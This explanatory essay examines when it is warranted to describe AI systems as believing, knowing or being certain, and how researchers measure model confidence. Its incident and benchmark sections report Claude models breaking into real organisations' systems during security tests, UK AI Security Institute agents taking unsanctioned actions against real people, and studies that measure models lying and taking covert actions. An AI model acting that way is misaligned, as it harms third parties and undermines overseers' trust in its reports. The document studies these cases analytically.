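# Describing AI systems as certain, knowing or believing, and the standard for doing so

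## What it means to call an AI system certain, knowing or believing

Developers, auditors and journalists often describe AI systems in words that people normally use for each other. They say, for example, that a model "believed" it was in a simulation, "knew" the right answer or "was certain" of a false one. Whether such an attribution is correct depends partly on facts about the system and partly on the standard for using the word, and writers who use the same word often apply different standards.

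Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Canberra". An observer might say that the model believes Canberra is the capital, is certain of it, or knows it. Saying that the model believes it means only that the model takes the claim to be true. Saying that it is certain means that it also has no doubt. Knowledge requires that Canberra actually be the capital, and it also depends on how the model reached its answer. If the model had answered "Sydney", it might still have believed that, and even been certain of it, but it could not have known it.

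### Belief and certainty

Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, define belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. Beliefs also affect action and reasoning. Someone who believes that it is raining tends to act in ways that would suit her wishes if it were raining, and she takes the rain for granted when she reasons about other things. An investigator can test for these effects in a system as well as examining the words it produces.

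To believe something is to regard a proposition as true. A proposition is what a full sentence expresses, and it is either true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) divides reports of belief into a subject, an attitude and a proposition, and this division is worth using for AI systems too. Evidence can bear on "The model believed that the server it was attacking belonged to a real company" because the sentence includes the proposition the model is said to believe, whereas nobody could check "The model knew about the internet", which contains no proposition.

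Philosophers disagree about what makes someone a believer. On representational accounts, a believer has an inner representation of the proposition that plays the right part in reasoning and action. Dispositional accounts define belief by the pattern of actual and potential behaviour and treat inner structure as incidental. The same entry describes an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and behaves in every way like his neighbours. A dispositionalist would say that he believes tax returns are due in April, whatever is going on in his head. To find out what a model believes, a representationalist will want to look inside it, while a dispositionalist will want to watch it in many situations. Two competent people can therefore disagree about a model's beliefs even when they have the same test results.

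Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 to 1. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* describes how Bruno de Finetti tied credence to betting. On his account, someone who regards 80 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if Berlin is the capital of Germany has a credence of 0.8 that it is. Psychological certainty, the state of having no doubt about a proposition, is naturally a credence of 1. It is less clear where plain belief falls on this scale. Some philosophers equate it with a high credence short of 1. Others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* notes, require something closer to a commitment. On their view, someone who merely thinks a candidate is the favourite does not yet believe outright that she will win.

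Psychological certainty requires neither truth nor good evidence. A man can be fully convinced that it is raining in Paris when it isn't and he has no reason to think so. A proposition is epistemically certain for someone when their evidence puts it beyond doubt. English often uses the same wording for both kinds of certainty. "It is certain for Peter that John is not sick" may mean that Peter has no doubt, or that Peter's evidence, such as a doctor's word, settles the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) points out that a belief may also have the highest possible epistemic standing while the person who holds it, without knowing this, is less than fully confident. Philosophers dispute whether epistemic certainty guarantees truth, and whether something can be called "certain" if there is any doubt about it.

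The ambiguity can mislead readers when the subject is an AI system. "The model was certain that the website was fake" describes the model's state, but a reader can easily think it means that the evidence the model had supported the conclusion.

### Knowledge

On the traditional analysis of knowledge, a subject S knows that p if and only if p is true, S believes that p, and S is justified in believing that p. The truth condition is the least controversial. Most epistemologists accept it, and when people say that many voters "knew" Hillary Clinton would win in 2016, they regard it as an exaggeration. The philosopher Allan Hazlett has argued from such talk that "knows" does not require truth. On the majority view, "the model knew that it was in a simulation" is false whenever the model was not in one, however convinced it was.

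A justified true belief may still fall short of knowledge. Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* describes a man, Smith, who has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, because the company president has told him Jones will be chosen and he has counted the coins. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he too happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good reason for it, but it is not knowledge, because it is true of the coins in his own pocket, which he never counted. A language model may be in a similar position when it reaches a correct answer through a mistaken step, and an examiner who marks only the final answer will not notice the mistake.

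Some philosophers recognise a weaker sense of "knows" that requires only true belief. A teacher who wants to find out how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria counts those who answer "Vienna", without asking for their reasons. A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, may likewise score only final answers, and "the model knows" in a report on such a test should be used only in this weak sense. Knowing also doesn't require certainty. "I know it for certain" is a stronger claim than "I know it", so knowing is not the strongest of the three descriptions of the Canberra answer.

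### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a large arrangement of numerical weights that training has adjusted, and it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe its basic operation. The network computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far:

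P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Software then picks a token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. If the network gave "Canberra" a hypothetical probability of 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.06, sampling in proportion would produce "Sydney" in about six runs out of a hundred, with no change in the network's weights. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution. A single answer is therefore only one draw, which is weak evidence that the model is certain of, knows or believes something. The 0.90 is the probability of a particular word at a particular place, and it may differ from the model's credence that Canberra is the capital, because other words could express the same proposition.

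Developers first train the network to predict text from a large corpus, then train it further on sample conversations and people's rankings of its responses. This second stage can shape the manner of its responses as well as their content, so a firm or hesitant tone may be a result of training that indicates little about any underlying state.

Many recent models also write a chain of thought, text that sets out reasoning before the model answers or acts. The network produces this text token by token, like its other output, and the text becomes part of the input for everything that follows. The chain of thought is an obvious place to look for signs of belief, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that whether its reasoning is valid can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct. Investigators can check how the text affects later output by resampling, which means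 running the model again from a chosen point, often after editing the text before it, and seeing what changes.

The network turns incoming text into probabilities by computing intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to read some property from the activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information. To show that the model also uses it, researchers have to alter the activations and find that the output changes accordingly.

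### Who makes attributions, and what depends on them

Benchmark reports contain some of the most explicit definitions because scoring requires a clear rule. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when it is not pressured to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. They ask the question neutrally three times, add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict. They also use a separate prompt that gives the model a reason to state something false. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, and record an inaccuracy if the belief itself contradicts the facts.

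Ren and colleagues measured accuracy and honesty separately across 27 models. Accuracy rose with training computation (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Those models and their scores are now out of date, but a test that scores only whether answers are true still cannot distinguish a model that lies from one that is wrong. A weakness of the method is that it builds the intent to mislead into its scenarios and does not check for it case by case.

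Attributions also appear in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its safety tests, and the definitions behind them can greatly change the reported results. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the rate of covert actions on an impossible coding task fell from 57% to 2.1% when the evaluators adopted a stricter definition of deception for that task.

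Incident reports use attributions to explain what went wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests, and explained that the models apparently believed their targets were part of a simulation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), published the same day, stated this as fact about one of the models. Anthropic later withdrew the claim in its strong form, because it had relied solely on what Claude said it believed. The attribution had made the incidents look closer to operational failures resulting from a misconfigured test network. Without it, the models' own conduct needed explaining.

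Deception depends on belief more than any other charge against a model. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard philosophical view that to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief in someone, and to lie is, roughly, to assert something false that one does not believe. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) applies this idea to language models, and its definition of deception requires the model to be trying to create or maintain a belief that it considers false itself. By that definition, nobody can call the answer "Sydney" deceptive without first establishing that the model believed otherwise. The labelling rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) are consistent with this, since they don't count an ordinary mistake as deception or a contradiction alone as sufficient evidence of it.

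This requirement is hard to meet, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this difficulty is the main bottleneck in research on detecting deception. Testing a detector requires reliably labelled examples, and labelling them requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals, which may be indeterminate for current models. For example, a prompt meant to make a model lie may change what the model believes, in which case its false statement is better described as honest. Ren and colleagues try to avoid this problem by excluding prompts that present supposed new evidence. But Smith and colleagues use an item from MASK to illustrate a different worry, that the model may treat the scenario as an instruction to play a role.

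Other researchers define deception without referring to mental states. *AI Deception* (2025) applies the term to behaviour that induces false beliefs and serves the system's objectives. This definition works for sorting risks. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) accepts that an earlier behavioural definition does too, but finds it too coarse to explain why a model produced the misleading output. Williams and colleagues add that trying to detect deception from a model's internals presupposes a definition that includes mental states. The behavioural definition may therefore be enough for a regulator deciding whether to restrict a product, but it will not be enough for an engineer who has to find out what went wrong inside it.

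### Certainty in the model and certainty about it

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In its *Incident Report*, the institute wrote that it "cannot yet be certain" when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. "Certain" here describes the institute, so the sentence is compatible with the agent having had no doubt or a credence of 0.5.

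How certain a model is and how certain people can be about the model are independent questions. If a model answers "Canberra" in half of a thousand neutral runs and "Sydney" in the other half, an observer can be nearly sure that the model is not certain. If a model writes once that it is absolutely sure, the observer has very little reason to trust that statement. A single claim can involve both kinds of certainty, as when an auditor has a credence of 0.6 that the model's credence was above 0.95. Readers who confuse the two will take an auditor's caution as a sign that the model was uncertain, or a model's emphatic wording as a sign that the finding is well supported.

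Anyone deciding whether an attribution is warranted should first specify which system it describes. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its reasoning that its target was a real company, while Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, so a sentence about what "Claude believed" could be true of one model and false of the other. The next step is to gather evidence about that system from its answers, chain of thought, behaviour under resampling and activations. Judging the evidence requires a standard for when the attribution counts as correct, including how strong the evidence or the confidence must be. If people still disagree, they should find out whether they disagree about the facts or about what the word means before running more tests. The final wording should state which system and proposition the attribution concerns, and what evidence and standard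 support it.

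## Deciding which system is meant and whether such words can apply to it

Suppose a travel company sells a chat assistant called Mia. The company rents a language model from a developer and adds web search, a store of notes about each customer, and instructions to speak as a cheerful agent living in Sydney. A customer mentions that she is allergic to peanuts. Whether Mia now knows this depends on what "Mia" refers to, and there are at least four candidates.

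The chat doesn't change the trained weights, so they contain nothing about this customer. A running instance is the model processing one conversation. The instance in this chat has the customer's words in its input and can use them to pick a restaurant, but an instance in another chat can't. The whole product includes the search and the notes, and it can use the allergy information in next week's chat if the software saved it. The character is the cheerful agent in Sydney.

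Leaving aside whether a machine can know anything, "Mia knows that the customer is allergic to peanuts" is true of the instance but false of the weights. But every instance can name Canberra as the capital of Australia because the weights encode that fact from training, so it is natural enough to say that the model itself knows it. "Mia believes that she lives in Sydney" is true at most of the character, as it is true of Sherlock Holmes that he lives in Baker Street.

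Writers often use one label for several of these. For convenience, Frankish (2024) uses "LLM" in *What are large language models doing?* to mean a large language model together with a chatbot application. He says so, but many writers don't explain their usage. This matters because a finding about a product with search switched on may be false of the model alone.

### What could own a belief

Philosophers disagree about which of these candidates, if any, could have beliefs. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, holds that users are talking to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out his reasons and dispute part of his conclusion. Chalmers looks for a single system that actually processes the inputs and produces the outputs, lasts through a conversation, and has coherent beliefs and desires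 that match the ones it appears to have. The model in the abstract meets these criteria poorly, because it is a mathematical function that never changes, and its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no single set of beliefs fits it.

The hardware is also a poor candidate for the system meant, because a data centre may send successive turns of one conversation to servers in different states, and a single chip may be working on many conversations at once. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* describes Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart, which the shopper deals with as one persisting cart even though machines around the world implement it.

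The remaining candidate is the running instance, but products sometimes switch models mid-conversation, for example from a standard model to one that reasons at length. Chalmers counts the whole thread as one interlocutor, while Beckmann and Butlin count a separate mind for each model because of how a model carries information forward. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for every token and uses them, through attention, when it processes later tokens. In an experiment they cite, Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A feature representing "rabbit" became active in the model's activations before the new line began, and then steered the wording towards that ending. If a different model had taken over after the line's opening words, "His hunger", it would have received the text so far but not the stored results. It would have computed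 its own, and might have planned to end on "habit" instead. When the same model moves to another server, it rebuilds almost the same stored results from the transcript.

Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks the lasting partner in conversation is an illusion, because little besides the transcript connects one step of the computation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that in Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 positions). The number alone doesn't make the links psychological, and their argument depends more on what the links carry, such as the plan to end on "rabbit".

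A long conversation can also change a model's behaviour so much that the beliefs attributed to it at the start no longer fit. Lu and colleagues devised a conversation that gradually leads the open model Qwen 3 32B out of its usual assistant manner and into claiming to be conscious. Beckmann and Butlin shifted the model's stored results for this conversation by about 15% towards the assistant manner, but only at the positions of its own earlier replies. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. Each time, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the edited model called itself a "language model".

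Results like this lead Beckmann and Butlin to suggest that a persona, a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits, might mark the boundary of a mind. On their instance-persona view, a new mind begins when a conversation changes to another persona. A critic can object that most people regard Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his head, as the same man before and after. The new persona also has access to everything the old one stored. On their model-persona view, one mind includes every stretch of any conversation in which a given model adopts the same persona. If two users credibly told two instances incompatible things about a recent event, one mind would then believe both p and not-p. Beckmann and Butlin answer that such a mind has branches with different experiences, and that this is no stranger than a person believing different things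 at different times. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) makes the more basic point that controlling a disposition does not by itself tie separate stretches of computation into one lasting subject.

An auditor doesn't need to settle most of these questions. The evidence in an incident usually comes from transcripts of particular runs, so the running instance is a sensible default subject for words like "believed". Saying "the model believed" generalises beyond those runs and needs evidence from many of them. If the product changed models partway through, the attribution should cover only the part one model produced.

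Attributing beliefs needs the most care when a model is playing a character. Beckmann and Butlin report that when Sturgeon and colleagues had models play historical figures convincingly, the models' internal representations of what is true stayed largely intact. A model speaking as Charles Darwin therefore need not share Darwin's beliefs. But Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in the activations that encodes whether the model represents a claim as true, and what it encodes depends on the persona, so there may not always be a neutral believer behind the character.

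### When the knowledge that counts is the programmer's

Courts have also had to identify whose knowledge is meant. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal case about automated trades, the dispute depended partly on what one side had known, although nobody on that side was aware of the trades when they happened.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that calculated its prices from other traders' orders. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case there were too few orders to work from. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and failed to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. Orders on the exchange gradually ran out. Quoine's software then flagged two customers trading on borrowed funds as unable to cover their loans, and it bought ether on their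 behalf at the best price available, which was now B2C2's fallback. Thirteen trades went through at about 250 times the market rate, bringing B2C2 some 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued in its defence that the customers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 had known this or should have. The majority held that when deterministic algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input, make a contract, the court must look at the programmer's state of mind from the time of programming until the contract is made. The judges therefore asked whether Boonen, the programmer, had known when he set the fallback price that only a mistaken party would ever accept it, or whether a reasonable person in his position would have known. They also asked whether he was acting to exploit such a mistake. They found that he had mainly wanted to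 keep the software running and protect his company from the unexpected. Quoine lost on breach of contract but won on a separate claim about breach of trust.

Jonathan Mance, dissenting, thought this test was impossible to meet, because Boonen would have had to foresee that night's events or believe that any trade at his price, whenever it happened, could only be a mistake. Mance, who described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the actual circumstances. He pointed to an email Boonen sent at 6.15 the next morning, reporting a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought the email came too late, since it showed at most what Boonen believed after the trades. Mance thought it showed that Boonen would have recognised the error at once had he been watching.

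None of the judges decided the case by asking what the software itself knew. A court's finding that a company knew something its software acted on is not evidence that the software had a belief.

The majority's method is hard to apply to language models. It works because Boonen's reasons explain why the price was 10. A language model with its randomness switched off also gives nearly the same output for the same input, but no engineer chose its replies. The court had described B2C2's software as unable to develop its own responses to varying conditions, which is plainly not true of a language model. The trial judge had expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said "to have a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses the undecided case of algorithms that can give different outputs for the same input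 and run with no human in the loop.

Mance's test is easier to apply to AI systems. An auditor can ask whether a competent engineer, given the same input as the agent, would have realised that the target was a real company. This establishes what the agent's evidence supported without settling what the agent believed.

### Whether researchers mean such statements literally

Once it is clear which system is meant, the next question is whether words like "believes" and "is confident" can be true of it or are only a manner of speaking. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) examine this for credences (degrees of confidence). They argue that researchers who say how confident a model is generally mean it literally. Such statements look like statements of fact, and researchers support them with measurements, which suggests they think there is a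 fact to measure.

Keeling and Street then reject two ways of reading the statements as shorthand. The first is that "the model is 75% confident" refers only to the probability the network gives to a token. That would be plausible if researchers spoke only of a model's confidence that one word will follow another, but they also speak of its confidence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The second is that researchers are describing a useful number they have got the model to produce, and are claiming nothing about any state behind it. This fits some engineering work, where the numbers only need to match how often the model is right, but it doesn't fit the aims that many researchers state. These researchers want models to be honest about their own confidence, and they warn that a model could produce accurate numbers merely by imitating a person who gives accurate ones. That warning makes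 sense only if the model's confidence is something other than the number.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, likewise reject the idea that "ChatGPT understands questions" is loose talk or pretence. Among other things, they consider how people retract such statements. Someone who loosely says that it is three o'clock will usually correct this to 2:58 when pressed. Anthropic withdrew its strong claim about what its models had believed because the evidence was thin, whereas a figure of speech would not have needed evidence.

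But if models have no credences, every literal report of one is false, no matter how careful the measurement. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They set aside what models report about their own confidence, since training teaches models to mimic human language. A better argument would be that credences explain what models can do, such as navigating a simulated space from written descriptions, but statistical patterns in language might explain that too. Probes can predict from a model's activations, better than chance, whether a statement is true. However, the state they detect might not be a belief, since a desire whose strength happened to track the truth would give the same result. Even a belief-like state might not come in degrees, as a credence must.

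### What a system would need in order to believe something

Millière and Buckner trace the wider dispute over language models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. The dispute over whether these models have beliefs is largely about whether prediction, inner states, patterns of behaviour or plain observation should decide the question.

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them to it and assuming it is roughly rational predicts its behaviour well enough. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, whose work Beckmann and Butlin discuss, apply this view to instances of language models. They assume that an instance wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, add any goals its prompt specifies, and predict its replies on that basis. The main attraction of the view is that anyone can check a system's behaviour.

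Critics think interpretationism attributes beliefs too easily. Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" for what a system has when its behaviour can be interpreted as if it had a belief, whether or not the belief is real. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used simple rules to turn users' sentences back on them, would qualify too. He also thinks philosophers must eventually decide whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual one. An interpretationist can reply that ELIZA's rules predict its output better than any belief would, so there is no reason to attribute beliefs to it. Attributing them to a large model, by contrast, is useful because nobody can forecast its replies by reading its weights. Interpretationism is also hard to apply in incident reports, because different combinations of belief and desire can predict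 the same acts. An agent that keeps attacking a server may believe the server is fictional and want to finish the exercise, or believe it is real and want to succeed regardless.

Representationalists care about prediction too, but they also want to look inside the system. If Mia's customer mentions her allergy and the model later steers her away from a satay restaurant, a representationalist will look for a representation of the allergy in the activations and check that it contributed to the choice. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act, and are more tentative about the dispositions.

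One objection to this test is that nobody applies it to people. A man who sees his neighbour take an umbrella may say she believes it is raining, though he has never seen her brain. Cappelen and Dever go further and argue that mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings, cannot help anyone discover a model's mental states. But the man has good reason to think that his neighbour's brain works much as his own does. He has no such reason with a network that learnt to produce human-sounding text in a different way, so it seems fair to ask for more evidence before saying that the network believes something.

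On Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositional account, believing something means fitting enough of the stereotype of a person who believes it. Someone who believes that a bridge is closed will typically take another road, say it is closed if asked, infer that the bus will be late, and feel surprised to see a car driving across. Someone who fits only part of this pattern may be in an in-between state, with no further fact about whether she "really" believes it. Language models could well be in-between cases. They often give the right answers and draw the right inferences, but their conduct may not match what they say, and it is unclear whether they feel anything.

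The standard objection to defining belief in terms of tendencies is that belief then can't explain behavior. If a driver's belief that the bridge is closed consists partly in her tendency to take another road, it is hard to see how the belief could be why she took it. When applied to a language model, the account must also specify which tendencies count, since rewording a prompt can bring out different ones. Experiments on whether models' behavior matches their stated beliefs therefore matter more on this account than on any other.

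Cappelen and Dever start from the everyday observation that ChatGPT, when asked what the capital of France is, understands the question and answers it. They treat this as evidence that does not depend on a theory of understanding. They then argue that anything able to understand and answer questions also has beliefs, aims and the rest of a mental life, and conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They say the argument does not presuppose functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role. They also hold that models can have evidence that justifies their beliefs, which makes it possible for models to have knowledge.

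The argument's weakest point is its observation, because an observer sees only a suitable answer, which a network trained on vast amounts of human writing might give without understanding anything. Cappelen and Dever reply that this kind of doubt overgenerates, meaning that it would also undermine observations nobody wants to give up. The link between abilities is also open to question. Understanding, believing and wanting go together in people, but a system built differently might have one without the others. Accepting the whole argument would still not settle whether an agent believed that a particular server was real.

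### Objections to using the words at all

Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that assigning a high probability to "Burundi" after a phrase about the country south of Rwanda is different from knowing that Burundi lies south of Rwanda. Shanahan accepts everyday psychological words as convenient shorthand but worries that people will forget it is shorthand and expect humanlike abilities that the system lacks. His argument is strongest against the bare model, which only predicts text, and he recognises that a larger system connected to the world might be different. His later *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) argues that disembodied mind-like entities deserve serious philosophical treatment.

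Krzanowski and Lipińska make the stronger charge that attributing such states to language models is a category mistake. A category mistake applies a word to the wrong kind of thing, as in "the number seven is asleep". If they are right, testing whether a model has such states is as pointless as testing whether seven is asleep. The charge is persuasive for a set of weights considered as a mathematical function, but much less so for a running agent that takes in information and acts on it. Whether such an agent can have beliefs also depends on what belief is, and an interpretationist will say that the charge assumes an answer to that.

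In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling, Shevlin and Street reply to two other common arguments against attributing mental states to models. The first is that models' apparently intelligent behaviour breaks down when the task changes slightly. The second is that the way training produces this behaviour explains it without any mental states. They find both arguments serious but not decisive.

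Cappelen and Dever attack cruder versions of the same arguments. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and adults remember events that never happened, yet nobody concludes that they lack minds. Poor performance is evidence about how a mind works more than about whether there is one. Critics who make the causal argument often move from "it predicts text" to "it just predicts text" without defending the "just". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. These replies remove some bad reasons for denying that models have beliefs, but they give no reason to think that models do have them.

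*Deflating Deflationism* argues that ordinary practice gives people some reason to attribute belief, desire and knowledge to models, if these states are understood in undemanding terms. Further evidence can overturn that reason, and the paper is more cautious about attributing consciousness. This position seems about right for incident reports, which rarely depend on whether an agent is conscious. It justifies using words like "believes" and "knows", but each attribution still needs its own evidence.

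Another proposal is to judge a model's outputs as claims to knowledge, without attributing states such as belief to the model. A reader can ask whether "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true, what supports it, and how often the system is right about capitals. That may be all someone needs to decide whether to rely on the answer. The approach fails for questions about the model's conduct, because it cannot distinguish a lie from an honest mistake.

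### Collecting evidence without choosing a theory

An auditor who has to report on an incident next month can't wait for philosophers to agree on an account of belief, so it is more practical to list, before testing, the findings that would matter on each account. The table does this for the attribution "the agent believed that the server belonged to a real company", where "the agent" means one running instance.

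| Approach | Would support the attribution | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | The belief, together with plausible goals, predicts the agent's steps better than the belief that it was in a simulation | The opposite belief, with equally plausible goals, predicts them just as well |
| Representationalism | The activations represent the server as real, and altering that representation changes what the agent does | A probe can read the information, but altering it changes nothing |
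| Dispositional account | The agent says that the server is real, draws the right inferences and takes suitable precautions, under many wordings of the prompt | It says so when asked but acts otherwise, or a small rewording reverses the pattern |
| Ordinary observation, following Cappelen and Dever | Competent readers of the full transcript agree that the agent realised the server was real | They disagree, or its later steps make no sense on that description |
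| Judging outputs only | None; the auditor can say only whether the agent's statements were true and well supported | None, for the same reason |

One experiment can supply evidence for several rows. Suppose the agent's input included a web page showing that the company was real. Auditors could run the agent a hundred times with the page and a hundred times without it. If it attacked in, say, 15 runs with the page and 80 without, an interpretationist could explain the difference by saying that the agent usually avoids harming real companies and that the page usually convinced it. The same runs would show a disposition to hold back when there are signs that a target is real. A representationalist would still want to know what had changed in the activations. If the attack rates were equal, the agent might have ignored the page, or believed it and not cared, so the auditors would need to look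 at its inferences and precautions before drawing a conclusion.

If the findings support the attribution on every account that allows one, the auditor can make it without defending a theory. Sometimes the findings will conflict. A probe might show that the agent's activations represented the server as real, and altering them might change a few minor steps, while everything the agent wrote and nearly everything it did was consistent with treating the server as a simulation. Some representationalists would say the agent believed the server was real, but most dispositionalists would not. The auditor should then report the probe result and the behaviour separately, because choosing between "believed" and "did not believe" would depend more on the theory than on the test results.

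## Measuring how confident a system is

Developers and researchers often put a number on a model's confidence, as in "the model was 90% sure that the company was real". They usually get this number by looking up the probability the network gives to the words of an answer, running the model repeatedly and counting how often it gives the same answer, or asking the model how confident it is. These methods can produce different numbers for the same answer, and philosophers dispute whether any of them measures a credence.

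### The probability of the answer's tokens

Anyone with access to the network's output probabilities can calculate the probability of a whole answer. It is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the question and the tokens before it:

P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The probability a model gives to a string is good evidence of what the model is likely to write, but it also depends on the wording. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives 0.45 to "Canberra", 0.40 to "The capital is Canberra" and 0.10 to "Sydney". Someone who looks up only the first string will report a confidence of 0.45, although the model gives a total of at least 0.85 to answers that name Canberra. The probability also depends on length. Keeling and Street calculate that a sequence of fifty words, each with a probability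 of 0.8, has an overall probability of about 0.000014. That figure is very little evidence of whether the model doubts what the sequence asserts.

Researchers often try to avoid these problems by asking a yes-or-no question and measuring the probability of "Yes". But "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the proposition, so their probabilities should count too. Some probability also goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so researchers might divide the total for affirmations by the combined total for affirmations and denials. Keeling and Street point out that this calculation still omits "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure", which also express attitudes to the proposition. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.70 and "probably" has 0.12, there is no obvious way to combine them into one credence.

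The result also depends on when the researcher measures it. If the model has just written a chain of thought ending "so the answer must be Canberra", the probability of "Canberra" as the next word will be close to 1, even if the reasoning was little more than a guess.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and counting how often it gives the same answer, even if the wording differs. If it names Canberra in 7 of 10 runs, they estimate its confidence in that answer at 0.7. This method doesn't require access to the model's probabilities.

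Agreement between runs measures a model's credence only if the model gives each answer in proportion to its credence in it. Most users of the method leave this assumption unstated, but Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) spell it out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. The variation between runs comes from the random choice of tokens, whereas a credence below 1 reflects uncertainty about the world. A system could just as well be unsure and always give its best guess.

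The sampling settings can also distort the count. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4. At a temperature of 1, about 60% of runs will produce "Canberra". At 0.5 the share rises to about 69%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature nears zero. Top-p, a common setting that restricts the choice to the most probable tokens, can have the same effect. These settings don't change the weights or any credence they encode. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature at which the developer trained the model, typically 1, and sampling from the full range of tokens.

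Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, is a refined form of this measure. Researchers group the sampled answers by meaning, add up the probability of each group, and calculate how widely the probability is spread:

SE = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here c is a group of answers with the same meaning, and p(c) is the total probability of the answers in it. If the token probabilities are not available, p(c) can be estimated as the group's share of the samples. Suppose ten runs produce "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times and "Sydney" three times. Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of 1.57 bits, but grouping the two wordings that name Canberra gives 0.88 bits. If all ten answers meant the same thing, the entropy would be 0.

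Semantic entropy describes the model's uncertainty about a question, not its confidence in a particular answer. It would still be 0.88 if seven runs had named Sydney and three Canberra. Low entropy isn't evidence of truth, since a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time. Ten runs of one model also shouldn't be treated like the opinions of ten people. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, collected judgments from 25 to 30 people on each of 210 uncertain inferences, and none of the eight reasoning models they tested reproduced the human pattern of variation.

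### Confidence that the model states

The simplest method is to ask the model for a probability, or to look for phrases such as "I am certain" in its answer. This works with any chat model and can be applied to a single proposition. Matta and colleagues note that it assumes the model can introspect accurately and put the result into suitable words or numbers. The model may also give a different figure when asked again.

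Language models tend to state their confidence in round numbers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 91.4% of the confidence figures ordinary chat models gave on one test were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought first. A stated 95% may therefore mean little more than "fairly sure".

### Calibration

Stated confidence is easiest to check against the facts. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence, the share of its answers at that level that are correct equals the level itself. Expected calibration error measures how far it falls short. Researchers sort the answers into groups (b) by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the group:

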